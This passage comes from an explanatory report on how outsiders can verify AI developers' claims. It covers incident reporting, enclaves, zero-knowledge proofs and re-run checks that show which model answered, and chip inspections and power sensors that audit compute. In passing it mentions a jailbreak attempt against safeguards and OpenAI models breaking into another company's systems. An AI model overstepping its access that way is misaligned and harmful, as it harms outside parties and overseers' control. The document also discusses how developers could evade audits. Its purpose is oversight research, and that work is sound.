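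Anthropic said in the statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. At the launch three days earlier, it had also acknowledged that UK AISI had made early progress towards one, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic warned readers only in the earlier one that a skilled team might soon get past the safeguards.

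### Why an incident record can't prove its own completeness

Bounties and red teams are used to find failures before they do harm, while incident reports describe failures that have happened or nearly happened. Brundage and colleagues proposed that a neutral organisation collect confidential reports from developers, remove the names and put the reports in a shared database, so that companies would not suffer for reporting honestly. At the time, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, was piloting an AI Incident Database, which volunteers and contractors had filled from public sources.

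Governments now receive some of this information directly. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. Neither arrangement gives the public a full list.

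Even when a developer publishes its incident list in full, readers cannot tell whether the list covers every incident. A company that reports three incidents in a year may have had only three, noticed only three, or chosen to report only three. The company with the best monitoring may well report the most, so a short list is not necessarily a good sign. Brundage and colleagues accepted that regular reporting shows a company acknowledges some incidents, but that showing it reports all of them would take additional mechanisms.

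A second, independent list can help. Suppose a developer reports 20 incidents in a year, outsiders separately record 10 from the same developer, and 4 appear on both lists. The developer has reported 4 of the 10 that outsiders know about, or 40%. If it reported the same share of all its incidents, the total would be about:

20 ÷ 0.4 = 50

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that neither list affects the other, which is doubtful here because developers are more likely to admit to incidents that journalists have already covered. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

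The method also fails for incidents that outsiders could not see. Anthropic's eleven-month lapse in filtering happened inside its own systems, so an outside list would probably have missed it until the company disclosed it. By contrast, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, at least one outside organisation had a chance to notice.

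## Proving which model was tested and what it computed

Auditors, red teams and bounty hunters can test only the model a developer gives them. If customers get a different one, the results may not apply, and customers will struggle to notice because a cheaper model's replies can look much the same. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, says it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running. It also notes that developers have their own reason to want such proofs, which would reveal tampering by an insider.

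### A fingerprint for the weights

A developer can fix a model's identity without revealing the model by running the weights through a hash function, the tool that makes an audit log hard to alter, and publishing the digest. The toy hash used earlier for a company's log works on the loan model too. For three of that model's fixed numbers (2, 4 and 3), it gives:

- 1 × 7 + 2 = 9
- 9 × 7 + 4 = 67
- 67 × 7 + 3 = 472, which leaves 72

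If the lender later changes the 2 to 0, so that the applicant's district no longer matters, the digest becomes 74. Someone who knows only the two digests can tell that the model has changed, but not how.

A cheat could easily find other weights that give 72, but with a real hash function, finding other weights that give the same digest is impossible in practice. Working back from a real digest to the weights is also impossible in practice, unless the model is so small that someone could try every plausible set. A developer can prevent such guessing by including a long random number with the weights before hashing them.

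A published digest doesn't prove that the lender used the matching model. It could publish 72 and run the model whose digest is 74. A person or trusted hardware has to compute the digest from the weights actually loaded, both during the test and when customers use the product. An auditor inside the company could do this for her own test, but she couldn't watch every server afterwards.

To identify a product, a digest has to cover its filters and standing instructions as well as its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a digest of the weights alone would not distinguish them, although one blocks far more requests than the other. Any change to the weights, even harmless rounding, also produces a new digest, and the digest does not show whether the change was harmless.

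### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A **secure enclave** shields the code and data inside it even from the machine's owner. **Remote attestation** is a signed statement from the hardware that tells a distant party which software is running there. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined the two into a procedure for testing a secret model with secret questions:

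1. The enclave starts up, and the chip hashes the firmware and software it has loaded. These hashes are the "measurements".
2. The enclave creates a public key, with which anyone can encrypt data for it, and a private key for decrypting the data. The chip signs the measurements and the public key with a secret key of its own that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and compare the measurements with those of software they have already inspected. If everything matches, they know that only this software can read what they send.
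4. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program.
5. The enclave hashes what it received, runs the test and releases a single overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

A second enclave then serves customers. It fetches the signed result from the log, hashes the weights the developer loads, and stops if they are not the tested weights. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result. A customer who got a dangerous answer could take this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

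Schnabl and colleagues built a working prototype that ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (weights) on Amazon's enclaves. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, the usual hardware for AI, so a 200-token answer took nearly two minutes instead of one second. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Most of the difference came from running the model on ordinary processors, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times on graphics chips that have enclaves.

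They also had to round the weights to fit the model into memory, which changes its fingerprint. So they did the rounding inside an enclave, which hashes both versions and signs a statement that the rounded one came from the original. This proves where the rounded model came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their tests, the rounded model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the graphics chip, though a difference in context size also contributed to the gap.

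Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Running the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers reduces this dependence for the result, but makes secrets less safe. Suppose there are three enclaves, each with an independent 5% chance of being broken. A false result would go undetected only if all three were broken, a chance of one in 8,000. But the model or the test questions could leak if any one were broken, a chance of about 14%. People with physical access to the machines have defeated enclaves, which is a particular concern when the developer under audit owns the machines.

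### From stand-in models to secret ones

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues listed the lack of enclaves on specialised AI chips as a gap to fill. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics chip to have one, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. The paper describes how OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested the H100's enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and UK AISI. They used a public model, GPT-2, in place of Anthropic's secret model and five rows of public biology data in place of UK AISI's secret questions.

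The trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on what to run. Each supplied a mock version of its asset, and a researcher used these to write the test program. After checking the enclave's attestation, both organisations read and signed the program. The enclave then ran it on the real assets, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes, but moving files and computing took only 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing and approving, even though they were all on the same call. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from the H100's enclave at under 5%. They were more concerned that the researcher could see the model's architecture, and that secrets might leak through the timing of messages when many chips work together. Participants also wanted a simpler sign that everything was in order, like the padlock in a web browser.

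The 2024 trial used public assets, so it did not reach what OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls the central milestone. The August 2026 pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reached it. AVERI tested the model with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry group that writes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method mainly as a way to stop test questions from leaking into training. Preventing leaks does not by itself show customers which model they are using. The replies they receive would also need attestations, as in the design by Schnabl and colleagues.

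Some companies already sell access to models inside enclaves, mostly to protect customers' privacy, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing this. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, gives reasons for caution. Intruders breached one provider whose server was running in a mode that bypassed the protection. An attestation also shows which code is running, but not whether that code has flaws. Four volunteer reviews of another service, including Miller's own, all missed the same flaw, and he knew of only one professional audit of this type of software.

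### Proof without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It proves cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the secret inputs. For a language model, the statement to prove is roughly: "I have weights that match this published fingerprint, and running this architecture with them on this prompt produces this reply."

A small example shows how someone can prove this without revealing the weights. Suppose a lender's model has only two weights, 2 and −3, which the lender keeps secret. The model multiplies the first by the applicant's income and the second by the applicant's debt, then adds the results to get a score. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 1 gets a score of 7, and the lender wants to prove that this score is correct.

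1. The lender locks the two weights in a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that prevents it from changing them later.
2. It picks two random numbers, say 11 and 4, as masks and locks those as well. It announces the score that the masks would give if they were the weights: 11 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 59.
3. The checker picks a random number, say 6.
4. The lender multiplies each weight by 6, adds its mask, and reveals the results: 6 × 2 + 11 = 23, and 6 × (−3) + 4 = −14.
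5. The checker works out the score with these as the weights: 23 × 5 − 14 × 1 = 101. This should equal 6 times the claimed score plus the 59 from step 2, and 6 × 7 + 59 is indeed 101.

With a suitable kind of commitment, the checker can also confirm, without unlocking the locked numbers, that the lender computed 23 and −14 from them. If the lender had claimed a score of 8, the total in the last step would have been 107, and the check would have failed. A dishonest lender could have hidden the error by announcing 53 instead of 59, but only if the checker then happened to pick 6. If she picks from a million numbers, the chance of that is one in a million.

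The weights stay secret because the checker sees them only in masked form. The 23 could have come from a weight of 2 and a mask of 11, a weight of 1 and a mask of 17, or a weight of 3 and a mask of 5. As long as the lender chooses masks from a large enough range, the checker learns nothing new about the weights from the revealed numbers.

Real systems are much more complex, but they also use unpredictable challenges to catch cheating and use random masks to keep secret data hidden. The prover usually gets its challenges by hashing everything it has locked in so far, so no checker has to be present to pick them.

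*Sable* (2026) describes a proof system whose main proof lacks these masks, so each proof reveals a little about the model. The paper estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, which a service proving a million replies a day would produce in half an hour. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

Other privacy techniques can support an audit but do not prove which model ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several that OpenMined combines with enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. For example, secure multi-party computation lets organisations compute a joint result without sharing their data with one another, and differential privacy adds noise to results to protect the individuals in a dataset. A developer could still use the wrong model with either technique.

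### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

For a long time these proofs were too slow for large models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) treats the 2024 system zkLLM as a milestone because it could handle language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proof systems work best with addition and multiplication, but language models also use other operations, like the loan model's rule that a negative number becomes 0. zkLLM handles these by having the prover show that each input-output pair appears in a public table. A table covering every 24-bit number would have almost 17 million rows, so another system in the survey splits long numbers into short pieces. Two tables for the 12-bit halves need only 4,096 rows each.

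*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described zero-knowledge checking as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models. That description was out of date by November, when Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve. Anthropic built this prototype with academic and industry cryptographers and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters.

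Sun Xiaowen's Chinese report *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) compares FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system tested on the same model. The zkLLM measurements below come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The hardware and exact tasks differed, so the table shows only the rough scale of progress.

| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make a proof | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
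|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 6.5 minutes | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| VerInf | 400 billion | 14.3 hours | 93.6 GB | 17.7 hours |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 58 seconds, or about 9 seconds each in a batch of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 seconds |

Part of the speed comes from the model's design. Maverick is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token. FlashProve proves the computation only for those weights. It also proves that the model chose the right experts, without revealing which ones.

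The provider first takes about 39 minutes to create a commitment to the weights. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that one commitment then covers about 16 million requests. A customer downloads about 6.5 MB once, plus a proof for each request, and can check the proofs on an ordinary processor without the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design for commercial services, uses fresh masks in each proof for every value that depends on the weights, so the secrecy guarantee does not weaken as the number of proofs grows.

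FlashProve's headline speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, including the prompt, but in the main test each proof confirmed only the first token of the reply. When FlashProve checked every token in a reply, proving took no measurably longer, and the speed counting only reply tokens was about 39 a second. A request can be at most 1,024 tokens long, or roughly 750 words. Many customers' prompts are longer than that, as are tests in which a model works as an agent for hours.

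Making a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as processing the same requests normally. A provider that proved every reply would need many times more chips, but proving one reply in a thousand would add less than 10% to its computing. FlashProve suits this kind of sampling because it makes its proofs after the reply has been sent. Sun notes that, because of this delay, a customer may act on a tampered reply before the proof exposes it.

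The proofs also cover a particular version of the model. The team started with weights that a third party had already rounded, then converted them to whole-number arithmetic. Commercial services usually calculate with decimals, which can occasionally produce different words, so a developer would have to serve the whole-number version or accept that some genuine replies would fail the check. The proof also does not hide the model's architecture, which some developers would want to protect.

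Customers also need to trust that the software correctly implements the mathematics. AI helped to write FlashProve, and the team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish its main security guarantees. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and Anthropic published the code so that others could do so. By contrast, the start-up Attestable announced that it could prove 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters, but according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August it had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the test.

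Auditors cannot yet ask for FlashProve. Anthropic describes it as "intermediate progress", as quoted in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (2026).

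### Re-running a random sample

The cheapest method is to repeat a sample of the model's work. The developer keeps a tamper-proof record of the model's replies, and a checker picks some at random, reruns their prompts on the model with the published fingerprint, and compares the results. If the developer had used a cheaper model for one reply in a hundred, a sample of 300 would include at least one of those replies 95% of the time. The developer must not know in advance which replies the checker will choose. The checker can also send her own prompts through ordinary customer accounts to avoid reading other people's conversations.

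Rerunning the same model does not always reproduce an honest reply exactly. Models pick words partly at random, so the checker needs the random numbers used for the original reply. Chips also round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant figures and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. Over billions of operations, such differences can occasionally change a word, and someone who secretly swapped the model could blame rounding for the mismatch.

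Several teams have therefore designed checks that tolerate small rounding differences but detect a change of model. In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves small fingerprints of the model's activations while the model generates text. Different types of chip running the same computation produce fingerprints that match closely enough to pass the check. A checker can test the fingerprints later with much less computation than the original run. In the team's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Activation-DiFR, a similar method listed by the research programme MATS, could distinguish a model from a copy with heavily rounded weights almost perfectly after two tokens of output.

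*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reduces the checker's work further by sampling the computation behind a single reply. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, and the checker examines one randomly chosen path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. But the checker sees the weights along that path and may miss errors elsewhere in the network.

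Secrecy is the weak point of all these methods. A checker needs a closed model's weights to re-run it, so the developer has to either give the weights to someone it trusts or let the checker re-run the model inside an enclave.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Secure enclave | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users must trust | The chip's maker, the software inside and the physical security of the machines | The cryptography, and that the code implements it correctly | The checker, and that the record of replies is complete |
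| Overhead | Under 5% on an H100; about 48 times the cost in the Attestable Audits prototype | 72 to 94 times the chip time for each reply proved | About 1% if the checker repeats 1% of replies |
| Largest model shown | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in a test with secret weights and questions | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Any model the checker has the hardware to run |
| Readiness | Pilots with real secrets; some commercial services | Research prototype | Open-source tools, mainly useful for models with public weights |

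For an audit in the next year or two, the enclave is the most practical choice for a closed model. It is fast enough for a full set of tests, and companies have already used one with real secrets. Its main disadvantage is that the developer may own the machines, or even run the cloud service too, as Google did in the August pilot. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that problem, but they currently take so much computation that they are better for spot checks than for whole audits. An audit could also use both, running all the tests in an enclave and confirming a few of the answers with a proof.

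A test in an enclave shows which weights were tested, but customers benefit only if the developer also proves that the replies they receive come from the same weights. That proof doesn't rule out that the developer is training another model on other chips.

### Genuine results from a poor test

All these methods can prove that a computation took place, but they can't show that the test was a good one. Of the six claims in the sentence about biological weapons, they can fully settle only the claim that the tested model is the released one. They can also confirm that a reported score is genuine. But even if OpenAI had published a flawless proof that o3 scored 59% on the virology test, the multiple-choice format would still have hidden o3's improvement over o1.

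Anthropic suggests that a developer could use FlashProve to prove its effort, for example by showing that a certain model had used at least a million tokens looking for flaws in a piece of software and found none. This would be better evidence than the company's statement that it had looked, since nobody could fake the attempt. But the proof would be equally valid if the million tokens had been used on badly chosen prompts.

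A developer that had the questions could also test twenty versions of a model in private and run only the one with the best score in the enclave. The public log would then contain one genuine result and no record of the other nineteen versions. The developer could even train the model on the questions first.

Keeping the questions secret from the developer, as in the August pilot, prevents this kind of rehearsal. But the public then can't judge whether the questions are any good, and an evaluator who publishes them can't safely use them again. Schnabl and his co-authors have the auditor and a regulator agree on the questions and the scoring program beforehand, so that at least one other party has read them, though the regulator would need staff who can recognise a bad test.

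## Checking claims about computing power

To find out whether a developer is training undeclared models, an auditor needs evidence about its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to oversee than data, algorithms or finished models. Training a large model takes so much electricity and equipment that outsiders can detect it. Governments can restrict who gets advanced chips. And anyone with the right records can count the operations (individual additions and multiplications) that chips perform.

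### Computing power available and declared

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues wrote that developers' figures for computing power were hard to compare because projects mix different chips, calculate at different levels of precision, and often start from an already trained model. They asked one or more laboratories to account for a single project's computing power in great detail and report whether others could do the same. They did not want to require such detail, because the work has costs and nobody knew how useful the results would be.

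They also suggested that an auditor could look for a gap between the computing power a company had and what it reported using on the audited project.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula that cloud companies could apply to each customer: a chip's top speed, times the share of it in use, times the number of seconds, times the number of chips. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (a one followed by 15 zeros), which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. It uses 40% of their capacity for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

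10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 10,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

If the developer declares one training run of 10^25 operations, about two thirds of the total is unexplained. There are several innocent explanations:

- The chips were answering customers' requests.
- Researchers ran small experiments, or started large runs that failed.
- The company used existing models to write training data or to run safety tests.
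- The chips did less work than the auditor assumed. If they averaged 13% of their capacity instead of 40%, the declared run would account for everything.

The developer might also have trained a second large model, trained the declared one for longer than it said, or lent the chips to somebody else. The auditor can't tell from the calculation which of these happened, but she can use it to ask the developer a specific question, and she knows how much computing the answer has to account for.

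A chip's top speed depends on how precisely it represents numbers. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) lists peaks for Nvidia's older A100 from 19.5 trillion operations a second in one format to 624 trillion in another. An auditor who assumed the wrong format could misjudge the chip's top speed by a factor of 32.

The unexplained computing could matter legally. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The declared run is at that threshold, and the unexplained two thirds would be enough for two more runs of the same size. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations until the government revoked it in January 2025.

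Here, arithmetic can show that something did not happen, which is rarely possible. Even at full speed, the 10,000 chips could have done only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, too few for a run of 10^26. This assumes that the developer has no other chips and did not switch to a faster number format. In practice, according to Ansari, the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own reports of computing power, and none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

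### Shavit's inspection scheme

To find out what the missing computation was for, an inspector needs evidence from the chips themselves. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme for governments to check companies or one another. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It would work as follows:

1. Software built into each chip pauses it at random moments, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, and copies the part of a model's weights in its memory. The chip stores a digest of this snapshot where its owner can't alter it, and the owner keeps the snapshot.
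2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. This contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, the random numbers, and copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. An inspector picks chips at random from a directory of who owns which. She checks each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the digests.
4. For each digest, the developer produces the transcript of the run that the snapshot came from.
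5. On a small, isolated set of computers that both sides trust, they restart the training from one saved copy of the weights, continue to the next, and see whether the results roughly match. They do this for only a few segments, because repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original.
6. Programs on the same computers check whether the run obeyed the rules, such as a limit on total operations or a ban on certain data. The inspector learns the answer without seeing the data.

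The inspector does not have to visit every chip. Suppose 1% of a developer's chips took part in an undeclared run. Each random inspection has a 99% chance of missing them, so the chance that 300 inspections all miss is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

Three hundred inspections would therefore find the run with about 95% probability, whether the developer owned 10,000 chips or a million. For the developer with 10,000 chips, 1% of the 90 days' work is 3.1 × 10^23 operations, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Larger runs are much easier to find. If the missing two thirds had gone into one secret run on two thirds of the chips, three inspections would find it with 96% probability.

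These figures depend on several assumptions:

- **The directory is complete.** Inspectors would never find a run on chips that are not in it.
- **The choice is random and comes as a surprise.** A developer that knew which chips the inspector would pick could keep them out of the run.
- **Every chip in the run holds a snapshot of it.** At one snapshot every ten days on average, about 5% of chips would have none after a month, which lowers the 95% to about 94%.
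- **Tampering leaves marks.** Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security, but expects most such attacks to damage it visibly.
- **The developer can't fake a transcript that fits the snapshot.**

The last assumption was the weakest in 2023, because researchers had shown that earlier kinds of training proof could be forged. Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would keep some of their tests secret, so a forger would not know every test the transcript had to pass.

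The directory looks more achievable. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips of the necessary quality, so governments could count chips as they left the factory and record each sale. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features the scheme needs. The same chips run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should be exempt. He therefore expected some chips to go unmonitored at first, and the guarantee would then cover only the monitored ones.

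Inspections do not seem to require a prohibitive number of inspectors. Shavit estimated that it would take around 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations, anywhere among ten million chips, within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

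### Proof of training data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address the problem of forged transcripts. They define a proof of training data as a procedure that a developer can use to convince a checker that particular data produced a given set of weights. Their version combines a rule for developers with a test for checkers.

The developer must hash its dataset and use the digest to generate both the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, a forger could choose convenient starting weights, or arrange harmless data so that training on it appeared to produce the real model.

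The test relies on memorisation. For a while after training on a passage, a model predicts it better than similar text it has never seen. Suppose, for example, that between two saved copies of the weights, the model's error falls from 3.0 to 2.8 on a passage but only from 3.0 to 2.95 on unseen text. The extra improvement of 0.15 suggests that the developer trained the model on the passage between those two copies. If the developer invented the second copy or skipped the data, there should be no extra improvement.

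A checker who tests 1% of the data in this way needs about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run. For a run of 10^25 operations, that is still about 40% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

Choi and colleagues tested the method mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. The method detected histories combined from two different runs, saved copies that were averages of real ones, and data the developer falsely claimed to have used. It could not detect data the developer had used but not declared, because a checker can't test for a passage she doesn't know about.

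Re-running a segment revealed undeclared data even when it added only 5% to that segment, but the checker has to re-run a segment that contains such data. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. Four random re-runs would include at least one with secret data 96% of the time if the developer had added it to half the segments, but only 22% of the time if the developer had added it to one. A large addition to one segment would also draw the checker's attention by moving the weights unusually far, but a modest one might not.

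The method is therefore weak on some of the claims that matter most for safety. A developer that says it removed papers on engineering viruses from its training data could have left a few in, and the method would miss so small an addition. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its data during training and there is no finished dataset to hash at the start. This gap matters more now that developers use reinforcement learning to train frontier models.

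### Measuring the electricity supply

Snapshots and transcripts come from equipment that the developer controls, but an inspector can collect her own data with a sensor on the power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached one to a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier could tell training apart from inference (running a finished model) and from other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

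A developer could try to disguise training as other work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded what permitted work looks like and flagged anything different. He ran a small model on one H200 GPU and hid bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among its ordinary work. The system caught all 188 of the bursts he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would need some way to combine the signals.

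The system depends on an uncontaminated reference recording. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of the recordings used to set the alarm's threshold, and detection of one disguised run fell from 100% to zero. False alarms did not increase, so they would not have warned the inspector, and the system would still have seemed to work if she had tested it on undisguised training. She therefore has to control what the chip runs while she records it.

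It is harder to tell from electricity use how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues found that power draw alone sets only a loose upper limit on hidden computing, because the same energy can run a few energy-intensive operations or many that each use less. An inspector can set a much tighter limit if she can also re-run the declared work and observe how the chips are operating. In the example of the 10,000 chips, a sensor might show that some of the unexplained work was training, but would not by itself show how much computing took place.

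### What exists and what is still a design

Most of the proposed hardware is meant for agreements between states, which would have more reason and more means to cheat than most companies. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that inspectors must check that declared work was what the developer said it was, and that no undeclared work took place in known or hidden data centres. They describe six largely independent ways to do this: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

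*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, open-source "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. Many such processors could pool their records and sign a statement that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. They could also state that nobody had ever used that group of chips for a run above the limit, a claim that ordinary records can hardly support. Trying to open the case would erase the keys used to sign these statements.

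The processor could also block work that broke a rule. This would give whoever set the rules a powerful means of control, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers versions of these guarantees ranging from software changes to custom hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler device that would record all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that a trusted set of computers could check it later.

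| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records | Billing data on chips, hours and power | Developers' own data centres; a way to combine records from several providers |
| Counters inside chips | The H100 already counts its operations | Protection against an owner who alters the count |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips | Tests on whole clusters, and against cheats who adapt to the sensor |
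| Traffic recorders | Designs | Suitable devices, and trusted computers to analyse the data |
| Guarantee processors | Designs | A secure working version, and chips that include it |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established practice in other fields | Evidence of how often they would expose a determined cheat |

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that counters an owner can't alter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. A project that started now would finish between 2032 and 2034. Until then, the strongest audits (AAL-4) will lack some of the hardware they need.

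A working demonstration can also be far from practical use. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* presents an enclave that lets two parties with different interests work together on agreed terms. The enclave runs on ordinary Intel processors, but the institute calls it "not necessarily deployable as is".

Baker and colleagues think that determined states could evade the technical methods until much more research is done, but that whistleblower and interview programmes could start with relatively little preparation. Staff who know about a secret training run can reveal it even if the chips kept no record. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

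### Computing power for outsiders

Brundage and colleagues also wanted governments to spend much more on computing power for universities, so that people with no financial stake could check the industry's claims. Academics could then run their own copies of large models, build open alternatives to commercial ones, and use AI to search for flaws in AI. They could also repeat a developer's training to see whether it took as many operations as the developer reported.

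Governments have since partly acted on this. The US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in 2025. If each chip ran at 40% of 10^15 operations a second, repeating the 10^25 run would occupy the whole machine for about 53 days. The researchers would also need the developer's data and code, which public money can't buy. Public computing is therefore more useful for testing released models and developing verification methods than for repeating the largest runs.

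Research on verification has used very little hardware. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on four Nvidia A40 chips, and Kimpson used one H200. Their methods may work less well on clusters of thousands of chips, where many more things can go wrong.

### Computing power as a guide to danger

Critics object that the number of operations is a poor measure of what a model can do, and a worse measure of whether it is safe. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues noted that experts disagreed about how much computing power mattered to progress in AI. A better training method can produce a stronger model from the same number of operations. Training a small model on a larger model's answers can also improve it with few additional operations, and Ansari lists this among the ways to get round a threshold.

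A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. Ansari reports that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training run 20 months from now will use about ten times as much computing power as the largest today.

The objection is even stronger for safety. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, so a verifier could not distinguish them by counting training operations.

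Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this. Shavit wrote that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities from the computing power used to train it, and that small models can do serious harm. Baker and colleagues say that even if inspectors verify that a run stayed below a limit, somebody still has to show that the limit addresses the danger. A threshold is useful as an easy way to decide which models to examine more closely, provided nobody treats a model below it as safe.

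The objection applies less to the auditor's calculation, because she is checking whether the developer has told her about all its models, not using computing power to measure danger. She can test any model she finds. But better training methods make her job harder too. If they cut the computing power needed for a dangerous model to an eighth, a secret run might involve one chip in 800 instead of one in 100, and she would need about 2,400 inspections instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of finding it.

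Shavit answered that the most worrying models may be those at the frontier, which need so many chips that inspectors can find them with few samples. That is reasonable for dangers that are new to society. But in a few years, an ability that only the largest models have today may take far less computing power to reproduce, and it will not necessarily be less dangerous.

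## What looking inside the model adds

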